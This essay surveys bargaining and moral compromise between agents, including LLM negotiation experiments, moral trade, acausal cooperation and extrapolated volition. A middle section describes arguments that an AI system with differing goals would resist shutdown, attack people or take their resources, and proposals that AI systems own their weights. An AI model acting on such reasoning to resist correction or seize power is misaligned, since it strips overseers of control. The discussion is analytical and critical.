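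Here the quantity determines how much value the buyer and seller can share, and the payment divides it between them. If demand is high, the best order is 80 units. By Liang and Xu's formulas, the buyer can expect about $4,561 in revenue from that order, and the units cost the seller $2,400 to make, which leaves about $2,161 to share. An order of 60 units would leave only about $1,795. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand.

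Liang and Xu compared the play of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the game's Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given its beliefs, and draws sensible conclusions about hidden facts from the other side's actions. The table shows the results when each model negotiated with itself.

| Models | Share of possible value created | Average rounds | Deals in which one side lost money |
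|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | – |

Overall, the agents created 95.4% of the possible value but took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium. If each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal, as in the main experiment, they kept only 66.2%. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, since a round of talks between language models takes only seconds.

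The agents probably did much better than those in AgenticPay because they knew how each other's profits worked and only one important fact was hidden. Uncertainty about the future can also be a problem. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated fairly efficient contracts when outcomes did not depend on chance. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings benefited both sides, although a simple program that made concessions step by step could still find agreements that did.

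### Who gets the value

Liang and Xu also found that a stronger model took a larger share of the value without creating more. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the value as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2% in the same role. The mixed pairs created 96.8% of the possible value, compared with 96.1% when each model negotiated with itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

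This fits what Anthropic found with Opus and Haiku, but the pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, created 98.7% of the possible value when it negotiated with itself, but it kept only 27.3% of the value as a seller against the best models from OpenAI and Google. Someone choosing an agent therefore can't assume that the most capable model overall will get them the best price. Liang and Xu didn't test any Claude models, so we don't know how Opus would have done.

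They also found that some instructions matter a lot. They told both agents how quickly a delayed deal lost value for each side, which set each agent's patience. The buyer got 70.9% of the value on average when it was much more patient than the seller, and 40.2% when it was much less patient. The buyer's equilibrium shares were about 91% and 13%, so the agents split the value more evenly than theory predicts. An instruction to "negotiate hard" may have little effect because it changes an agent's tone without changing which offers it should accept. Patience changes how much an agent loses by waiting, and in these experiments the other agent also knew about it.

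The factors that Liang and Xu varied explained only 15% of the variation between negotiations in how agents divided the value, and 7% of the variation in how much value they created. The rest came from other sources, such as the randomness in the models' replies. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the division, and the model's capability accounted for 66% of the explained variation in the amount created.

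### Checking a deal before it is final

Nearly all the loss-making deals in the supply experiment came from the weakest tier, mainly from two older models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, reached such deals in 36.2% of its negotiations, even though it was instructed to reject them. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weak models have a program check each side's profit before a deal becomes final.

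The standards that agents use to communicate don't require such a check. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't require a deal to be efficient or to leave nobody worse off. They built a program that checks messages against the rules of a negotiation before they reach the other agent. The program made results more consistent for both models they tested, though they ran only 30 trials per condition.

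This kind of check works well when a computer can calculate each side's profit. In Project Deal, it could only have compared a price with the limits in an agent's instructions. It would have approved the second snowboard if the price was low enough, because those instructions didn't include the fact that the buyer already had one.

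## Compromise between groups with different moral aims

The agents in Project Deal mostly traded things their owners wanted for themselves. People also disagree about what would make the world better, and groups on opposite sides of such a dispute may still have something to offer each other.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broadly human-level abilities. The winner can impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear.

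Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, fighting on is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to each.

Tomasik suggests a deal that both sides might prefer. The welfarists would remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that feel no pain. He estimates that the deal would be worth about 60 to each side, which is better than an even chance of getting 100.

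The deal works because each side cares more about some parts of its aim than others. Ecologists who mainly want diversity and majestic animals lose little if there are fewer insects, and the welfarists gain a lot.

### How the bargain follows the balance of power

To calculate a bargain, Tomasik supposes that the best possible deals satisfy

E = 100 − W²/100,

where W is the value to the welfarists and E the value to the ecologists. A deal worth 50 to the welfarists, for example, is worth 75 to the ecologists. He then applies the Nash rule, with fighting as the disagreement point. He works out the case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and the same formula gives the result for equal chances.

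| Welfarists' and ecologists' chances | Value of fighting (W, E) | Value of the deal (W, E) | Gain (W, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 | 11, 13 |
| 20%, 80% | 20, 80 | 34, 88 | 14, 8 |

When the ecologists are stronger, they refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, so the welfarists' share falls from 61 to 34. The welfarists still do much better than they would by fighting. They even gain more than the ecologists, because the ecologists lose little by making their first concessions.

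Some groups have nothing to gain from compromise. Suppose one group wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and neither is averse to risk. Each would value a guaranteed half of the universe's metal exactly as much as an even chance of getting all of it. Tomasik also describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is the total amount of matter, half of it would be worth M²/4 to this agent and an even chance of all of it would be worth M²/2, so the agent would rather gamble. He thinks such agents are rare.

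Groups that could both gain from a deal may still not reach one. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, no deal on Tomasik's curve would satisfy both. People may also refuse to put a price on values they regard as sacred. Offers of money can make them less willing to compromise, but they are more open to a deal in which the other side gives up something it holds sacred.

The agreement also has to last after one side gains control. Courts enforce contracts in peaceful societies, but there might be nobody who could enforce an agreement against a movement that controlled the most powerful AI system. Tomasik regards enforcement as an urgent research problem, since his calculations show why the two sides would want an agreement but don't show how they could rely on it.

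### Moral trade

People can make smaller deals of this kind in ordinary life. Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for any trade that people can make only because their moral views differ.

In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, while her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out. Both approve of Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, so they agree to give it their combined $2,000 instead. Neither has changed their mind about guns, but both think the deal makes the world better.

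The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then see the original donations as equivalent to $500 for gun rights. She would prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as she thought a dollar did more than a quarter as much good there as at her own charity.

Rebecca could still cheat by letting Christopher give to Oxfam and then supporting gun rights anyway. Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other side will do its part. They could build this trust by showing each other receipts, or by depositing money that they would lose if they broke the agreement.

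People also need what he calls "counterfactual trust", confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. In another example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of hers to the same cause if he stops eating meat. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, her donation did nothing for farm animals. A receipt can't show what he would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself. People buying vegetables don't have this problem, because they can be fairly sure that the greengrocer wouldn't have given them away for free.

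Ord expects counterfactual trust to be easiest in short deals between friends or people known for their honesty. A partner's moral theory matters too. Under most theories that judge actions only by their consequences, Rebecca should break the deal if nobody could enforce it or find out about a breach. Someone who believes that promises are binding would be a safer partner.

Attempts to organise moral trade have had mixed results. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states to swap votes. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Thousands of people made offers, and a court later found the practice legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to take matching donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before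 making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts.

### Cooperation without contact

Victoria and Paul can talk and check each other's actions. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that agents who reason alike have grounds to promote each other's values even if they can never communicate.

He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each decide once, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives $2 to every other player, and one who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. Yet a player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

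If the other 19 players are exact copies of you in the same situation, they will choose whatever you choose, so you can expect $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you defect. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". If the other players are only similar to you, your choice is weaker evidence about theirs. Cooperating costs you $5 and each additional cooperator brings you $2, so cooperating pays if it raises the number of others you expect to cooperate by more than 2.5.

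Real players often aren't this similar, or don't reason this way. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected.

Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe that he thinks probably contains a vast number of civilisations, most of them too far apart to ever affect one another. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has little suffering left. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or create a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value them. An agent elsewhere who cares mainly about art may live in a world with plenty of art but terrible suffering. If she reasons as you do, your decision to promote her values is evidence that she will promote yours.

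To get the full benefit, each of these agents would act on the same weighted sum of all their utilities, just as a machine shared by owners who agree about the facts would. No agent would give its own values extra weight just because they were its own. Each would also help agents that could never help it, because others in a similar position might be able to help it. Since nobody knows much about the values of distant civilisations, Oesterheld recommends broad measures such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants future AI systems to reason well about these decisions, because they may be better at working out what others value.

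Many philosophers reject the first step of the argument because they accept causal decision theory, according to which an agent should consider only what its action would cause. An agent can't cause a distant stranger to cooperate. Oesterheld replies that even a causal decision theorist who was about to be copied would want to commit to cooperating, since the copies would inherit the commitment. He acknowledges that this reply doesn't extend to distant civilisations that already exist.

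The connection between agents may also be very weak. Oesterheld replies that even a weak connection matters because there are so many agents. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. Some agents might instead be more likely to defect when you cooperate, but he sees no good reason to expect many of these, since learning that one stranger cooperates would normally make us expect more cooperation from others.

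He doesn't think the argument has much force between people on Earth. There are far fewer of them, and they can usually learn something about what others will do, which makes their own choice less informative. They can also reward and punish each other directly.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, found that the gains from cooperation can fall quickly when agents are unsure whether others with different values exist. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and four times the resources do only twice as much good for either kind's values. If each agent thinks that half of the others are of the other kind, Treutlein's formula gives a gain of 41%. The gain drops to about 5% if each thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if each thinks a tenth are. The gains fall more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster.

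Agents who never meet also have no obvious disagreement point. Smaller groups may do better by breaking away from a universal compromise, and the other agents can't negotiate with them to stay. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, says in its *Overview* that the subject isn't currently a research priority. For now, the argument is an interesting challenge to the idea that trade requires contact, but a weak basis for decisions that involve large sacrifices.

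### Trading with AI systems that have other goals

Developers could try to make cooperation worthwhile for an AI system whose values differ from its principal's, instead of aligning the system with those values. An AI system that cared only about making paperclips could do useful work for a wage and spend the money on paperclips. Developers could then tolerate errors in the system's goals that might otherwise be disastrous. But this works only as long as the system expects to get more by working than by taking what it wants.

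Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law gives such a system little reason to expect this. An AI system is its developer's property, and if its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't achieve its goals if the developer shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

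They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, people and AI systems each get 6 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could, for example, offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce many small contracts, though not a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if it were broken. Each small contract would give both sides a reason to continue the relationship.

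In the example, if future trade is worth another 5 to each side, peace is worth 11, so attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 2 instead of 0. As with the two hunters and the stag, both sides also need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein say that contract rights are not a complete solution and that catastrophic conflict could still occur in many ways.

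They doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough without trade, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. Such a right also benefits AI systems mainly by making people worse off, while a contract can benefit both.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system should own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Nobody could take this property away. The proposal rests on the claim that a superintelligent AI system's main reason to seize power would be that people could turn it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues instead that a legal system could give AI systems rights and still allow people to shut down a dangerous one. It suggests that people may need a framework of rights in order to negotiate with advanced AI systems for mutual benefit.

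The off-switch leaves an AI system with some reason to fear people, but permanent ownership would give people little protection if they had misjudged the system. Misjudging the system seems like the worse risk as long as developers can't reliably check its goals.

### Would a far stronger party need to trade?

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system could gain from trading with people even if it could do everything better than they can, because trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less to do a task. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. The AI system gives up five designs to make a repair, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system gives the person three designs in exchange for a repair, both gain two designs.

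This shows that a mutually beneficial price can exist, but the person might not be able to live on it. The argument also leaves out theft. If the person's land and electricity could support another machine that made 20 repairs an hour, the AI system might gain more by taking them than by buying the person's labour.

Defenders of trade reply that taking over would be risky even for a very capable system, because the plan could fail or an accomplice could expose it. *Against Coercion* adds that AI systems would want legal protection from one another. Today's systems also have some reason not to establish a practice of robbing the weak, since newer models will make them obsolete. These replies are plausible if there are many AI systems and their laws also protect people, but much less convincing if one system dominates or if several could merge, as Dai proposed.

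On Tomasik's curve, the weaker party's share depends heavily on whether it has any power at all. Suppose people had a 1% chance of winning a conflict with an AI system, and his formula described the possible deals. The Nash rule would give people about 6 and the AI system about 99.6, compared with 1 and 99 from fighting. People would get about six times as much, and the AI system would also do slightly better. But if people had no chance of winning, the AI system would already expect 100 from fighting, so people would get nothing.

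### Power instead of merit

Tomasik accepts that such compromises follow the principle that "might makes right", and says this seems unavoidable. If the ecologists' chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, they get a better deal even though their moral arguments are no better.

Tomasik replies that the outcome of a fight also depends on power. With a 20% chance of winning, the welfarists can expect only 20 from a fight, compared with 34 from the deal. They can also keep believing that every animal's suffering matters equally while they negotiate. These are good reasons for a weak group to accept a deal, but they don't make the result fair. Tomasik gives the example of a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves. A compromise today would be more than 99% against slavery, because opponents of slavery hold almost all the power. A compromise based on power would have favoured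 slaveholders in a society they controlled.

If each side's share depends on its power, both sides also have a reason to spend resources to become stronger before they negotiate. Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he wouldn't want it to settle for too little now.

### Threats and invented demands

A group can also improve its share by threatening to make failure worse for the other side. Suppose the two movements are equally strong and would each get 50 if the talks failed. The ecologists then credibly threaten to respond to failure in a way that would leave the welfarists with 10 and themselves with 40. The Nash rule now gives the welfarists about 48 and the ecologists about 77, which is 14 more than the ecologists would have got without the threat, even though they never carry it out. The welfarists end up with less than the 50 they would have had if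 the two sides had fought without the threat. Treutlein proves that bargaining from such a "threat point" can leave someone worse off than no cooperation.

One answer is to start from what each side would do if it weren't trying to influence the negotiations. An agent could also refuse offers that would make threats profitable, as Yudkowsky suggests doing with unfair offers. Both remedies require the agent to tell a threat from a sincere aim, which may be hard because ecologists who wanted the terrible thing for its own sake would look much the same as ecologists making a threat. Treutlein thinks explicit threats shouldn't matter between agents who never communicate, but he leaves open whether threats could still affect what they regard as a reasonable compromise.

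People might also invent demands just to trade them away. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this with insurance, which makes people more careless but is still useful. He thinks that if such offers clearly did more harm than good, people would stop making them.

That may be too optimistic. Victoria's offer to Paul could do good by itself, but many strangers might eat more meat because they know vegetarians make such offers. She would get the benefit of her own deal but share the harm with other vegetarians, so she might not have enough reason to stop making offers.

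### Those who cannot bargain

A deal can also hurt people who take no part in it, or make the world worse according to their moral views. Ord expects this to be rare if people of all views trade, and thinks many deals will also please outsiders. But some of those affected, such as wild animals, can't trade. In Tomasik's example they have the most at stake, yet their interests affect the deal only as far as the ecologists and welfarists care about them.

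Oesterheld's approach has a similar gap. It gives agents a reason to help others who reason as they do, but not young children, most or all animals, or philosophers who accept causal decision theory. He says he cares about all of them anyway, and that cooperation can't replace this kind of concern.

Tomasik answers that people who care about beings that can't bargain can do so on their behalf. If some factions want to run programs that suffer as a side effect, people who object could give up some of their own resources in return for the use of painless programs, even if these cost a little more to run. The programs' protection would depend on how much their defenders had to offer. Similarly, if the welfarists lost all their power, the bargain would no longer protect the animals, unless someone persuaded the ecologists to care about animal suffering.

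## Deliberating together about which principles to adopt

If someone did persuade the ecologists to care about animal suffering, the animals' protection would no longer depend on a bargain, because the ecologists would want to protect them too. Deliberation may therefore change the parties' values, whereas helping and trading work with the values they already have.

In the wetland and archive example, suppose B argues that A has no good reason to treat its own project as more important than B's. A accepts the argument and starts to count B's utility equally with its own. A now ranks the five outcomes by the sum of the two utilities, so "A serves B" rises from last place to first, with a score of 11.

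Before this conversation, the agents had been planning the full swap. The table shows how each set of values rates the change of plan.

| | Full swap | A serves B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A's earlier values | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| By A's new values | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| By B's values | 5 | 10 | +5 |

The change is a Pareto improvement by A's new values but not by its earlier ones. So we have to choose which set of A's values to use before we can apply the Pareto criterion to decide whether the conversation benefited A.

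A cautious rule would accept only changes that are good by both sets. Moving from no agreement to the full swap passes, and moving on to "A serves B" fails. This rule would give A some protection from manipulation, but it would also block honest changes of mind. For example, a slaveholder who comes to see that slavery is wrong and frees the people he has enslaved may lose a great deal by his earlier values.

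Moral agreement is attractive because it can end a conflict. If B also came to count both utilities equally, the two agents would rank every outcome identically. They would be in a common-payoff game, and neither would gain by withholding its labour. But they would first have to agree on a common scale for their utilities, and B might not get the scale it wanted even if it got its way on equal weighting.

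### Facts, principles and metaethics

When B told A that the archive contained records of the wetland's water levels, they were deliberating about facts. They could also deliberate about questions of moral principle, such as whether A should count B's utility equally. And they could discuss the metaethical questions of what would make such a principle correct and whether their disagreement has an answer at all.

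Philosophers often test principles using a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. As *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, you start with your intuitions about particular cases, look for a principle that explains them, and try it on similar cases. If the results seem wrong, you revise either the principle or the intuitions until the two fit.

Two agents could do this together. A might answer B's argument with the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that benefits so much more from everything than anyone else does that its interests always outweigh everyone else's. If B wouldn't give up the archive for such a creature, B needs a different principle or a reason why this case is an exception. Either agent may change its mind, but both could also reach an equilibrium and still disagree.

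What they should do next depends on metaethics. If the question has a correct answer, at least one of them has made a mistake, and it may be worth talking for longer. If it has none, they may both have finished reasoning, and trading would make more sense.

Wei Dai, who proposed that AI systems might merge, lists the main possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014). These possibilities have very different implications for agents who deliberate, such as A and B, though he doesn't discuss those implications.

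| Possibility | What A and B could expect from deliberation |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what to value, and most intelligent beings come to share the same preferences | A lasting disagreement means that at least one of them is mistaken, so they have reason to keep talking |
| There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind | They could agree about morality and still have to bargain over their other aims |
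| There are only facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into preferences | Each could correct the other's reasoning, but both could reason correctly and still disagree |
| There are no such facts, but each individual's reflection settles on one answer | Each could help the other to reflect, but neither could show that the other's final values were wrong |
| Reflection can take the same individual to different answers | The result may depend on who speaks first |
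| There are no facts even about what is rational | They may not agree on what counts as a good argument or a sensible bargain |

Dai suggests that under the fifth possibility, your values might depend on whether you drank coffee before you started thinking, or on the order in which you came across the arguments.

Dai considers all six possibilities plausible. Agents may well disagree about which is true, and this could cause trouble even if they are sincere. If A accepts the first and B the fifth, A will want to keep arguing until B sees its mistake, while B will want to settle the terms of a trade before the conversation changes what it wants.

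### Would reflection bring views together?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the prospects for moral agreement in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start by assuming that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People would reach such a future by agreement only if most of those with power arrived at an accurate moral view and wanted to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even under good conditions.

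People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying people's preferences matters will both want hospitals today. With far more powerful technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second might see little value in that.

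Social pressure also makes people seem more alike than they are. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Changes like this show that people's views can converge, but they don't show that arguments caused this.

People also haven't reflected for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, whatever direction each has taken, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have left them far apart. The comparison is a good warning against reading too much into present agreement, though it assumes that the walkers aren't all heading for the same landmark. If the better arguments tend to win, people's views will converge as they reflect more. Dai's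 list leaves open whether there is such a landmark.

MacAskill and Moorhouse question whether moral progress shows that there is one. Slavery has lost its defenders, and democracy is so widely admired that most dictatorships pretend to be democratic. But we judge history by values we inherited from it, so it isn't surprising that we approve of where it led. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop once human labour is no longer worth paying for.

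Past progress often relied on wronged groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and a company could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. A society could therefore miss the injustices that nobody speaks out against, even if it corrected all the others.

AI advisers could help by finding factual mistakes and errors of logic, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement. They could even simulate how a person's views would develop over millions of years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such help to greatly improve people's ability to reflect, but they doubt that everyone would want to follow the results. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. And if you learned that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger,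 you might still buy your partner a birthday present rather than spend the money on the stranger.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care about them, or that people who expect to care avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have no obvious reason to reach the same view.

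Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about almost everything that mattered. They would need to agree on which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had, and on which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories.

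This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree exactly, but a much weaker one against expecting the kind of agreement that cooperation usually needs. A and B don't have to share a theory of happiness to agree that they shouldn't flood the farm. The demand for precision comes from assuming that few futures would be nearly as good as the best one. A reader who thinks that many different futures would be can accept each step of the argument and still be hopeful.

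Agreement about immediate dangers can also hide a deeper disagreement. In a 2026 *Better Futures* discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse, a participant contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who want a radically different successor to take over. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should happen afterwards.

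MacAskill and Moorhouse find two possibilities more plausible than the common view that only humans would converge with one another on reflection: humans, AI systems and aliens might all converge, or even humans might not. Shared human preferences are too vague to single out one narrow set of moral views. If people did all reach the same one, the cause would probably be something outside human nature, such as the strength of the arguments, which could influence other minds too. Without such a cause, people would probably not converge either. If they are right, an AI system with unfamiliar values may not be a much worse partner for moral discussion than another person.

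### Trading over what argument leaves unsettled

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about combining deliberation with trade, where only some people need to find the right view and be willing to act on it. They could then bargain with everyone else.

Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the small group could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted, because one galaxy is plenty for the majority.

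Trade is harder when both groups always want more, as in the earlier example of paperclips and staples. They may still gain if they can use the same resources for both purposes. Suppose one group values bliss, the other values wisdom, and they share ten galaxies. A galaxy devoted to one group's aim is worth 100 to that group and nothing to the other.

| Use of the ten galaxies | Value to the bliss group | Value to the wisdom group |
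|---|---|---|
| Five each | 500 | 500 |
| All shared, each 90% as good as a devoted one | 900 | 900 |
| All shared, each 40% as good as a devoted one | 400 | 400 |

These invented numbers illustrate the condition for a deal. Sharing helps both groups only if each group values a society that is both blissful and wise more than half as much as one devoted to the group's own aim.

Groups with similar values may therefore have less to trade. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. No act of worship can serve both gods, so Annie and Bob may each find it easier to trade with Claudia than with each other. If deliberation only partly succeeds, it could make trade harder. For example, if Claudia converted to Annie's religion, Bob would lose a useful trading partner.

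The outcome also depends on how many resources the people with the right view control. One argument for optimism is that selfish wants can be satisfied. A person who becomes a million times richer can't eat a million times as many dinners, so a larger share of their money may go to moral causes. But by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth, yet they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

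Deliberation can also leave an agent more exposed to threats. Once A cares about the archive as much as the wetland, B's enemies can pressure A by threatening the archive, which wouldn't have worked when A cared only about the wetland. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. They also point out that on views where bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

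Much also depends on how groups make decisions. A majority could vote to ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right view.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can test them. He thinks general agreement is unlikely but sees trade as a real reason for hope.

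### Extrapolating what people would want

A machine might be able to predict where deliberation would lead and act on the result without waiting. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes this as the first task for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. It would then act where their wishes agreed.

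Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. This is like an assistance game, but Yudkowsky also wants the machine to account for changes in the goal itself. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, the machine shouldn't count the killing as something Fred wants.

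The prediction can fail in several ways, and Yudkowsky gives each a name:

- **Spread** means that the prediction is uncertain. Fred might come to want any of several things.
- **Muddle** means that his wishes conflict. He would complain if he got a banana, and also if he didn't.
- **Distance** means how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled wish held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, Yudkowsky thinks an 80% chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. If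 humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing.

Two days after writing these rules about agreement, he decided they might not belong in the first version. If every change needed broad agreement, people might be unable to correct the programmers' mistakes.

The proposal includes everyone, however little power they have, unlike a bargain between movements. One reason for including everyone is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the machine. Yudkowsky also imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to include the whole world. He thinks they would tell him the same, so he follows the advice himself.

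Including everyone doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose 80% of people would remain selfish however much they learned. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility. He still refuses to write a list of rights into the first version, because the programmers would then be ruling everyone else, and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

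Animals would be in much the same position as in Tomasik's compromise. The first version would consult only people, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts also apply here, because there are many ways to idealise a person and someone has to pick one. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He would accept any that made the world a good place to live. That is reasonable if all the results are decent, but the people who preferred another starting point would have lost something without ever hearing the argument.

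It is also doubtful whether this counts as deliberating together, because people exchange reasons only within the machine's prediction. Yudkowsky thinks the machine should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. This protects them from a very persuasive machine, but it also prevents them from checking whether the machine has understood them.

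### Norms that strangers could accept

Agents might agree on rules for living together while continuing to value different things. Critch applies this idea to civilisations so far apart that they can never communicate. Like Oesterheld, he thinks they could still have reason to cooperate. He suggests that each could ask which norms a wide range of reflective beings would accept, instead of working out a trade with one particular partner. He calls the result "acausal normalcy", where "acausal" means that neither side can affect the other.

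Critch compares this to what moral philosophers already do. He expects the norms to be fairly ordinary, and his main candidate is respect for boundaries. For example, a person should get consent before entering someone's home, and a civilisation should get consent before visiting another's planet. A rule about following this year's fashions is a much less likely candidate, because few other kinds of beings would have any use for it.

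Such norms would, for example, forbid B from taking over the wetland's equipment without asking, even if that produced the largest sum. But A could consent to any of the three swaps, so respect for boundaries doesn't determine which one the agents should choose. A very powerful agent may also see little need for others' acceptance. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically.

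It can be hard to tell whether agents who follow the same norm share a value or have made a compromise. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) gives the example of two AI systems that both decide not to occupy many star systems. One might hold back because of a bargain with distant civilisations, and the other because it thinks expansion is wrong. The first might change its mind if it came to believe that those civilisations didn't exist, but the second would not. Dai leaves this kind of bargain out of his list for the same reason. Beings who merged their preferences in a grand compromise would act alike, but that wouldn't show that there are facts about what to value.

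### Who persuades whom

Argument can change an agent's values without giving it a good reason to change them. Suppose A and B will carry out the full swap unless one of them persuades the other. If B persuades A, the result is "A serves B". If A persuades B that the wetland matters more, the result is the swap favouring A.

| | Change for A, by its present values | Change for B, by its present values |
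|---|---|---|
| B persuades A | −4 | +5 |
| A persuades B | +2 | −2 |

If A and B are equally likely to persuade each other, B should welcome the conversation and A should refuse it. A has reason to talk only if it is more than twice as likely to persuade B as to be persuaded, and B has reason to talk as long as that ratio is below two and a half. So unless the ratio falls in that narrow range, one of them will prefer not to talk.

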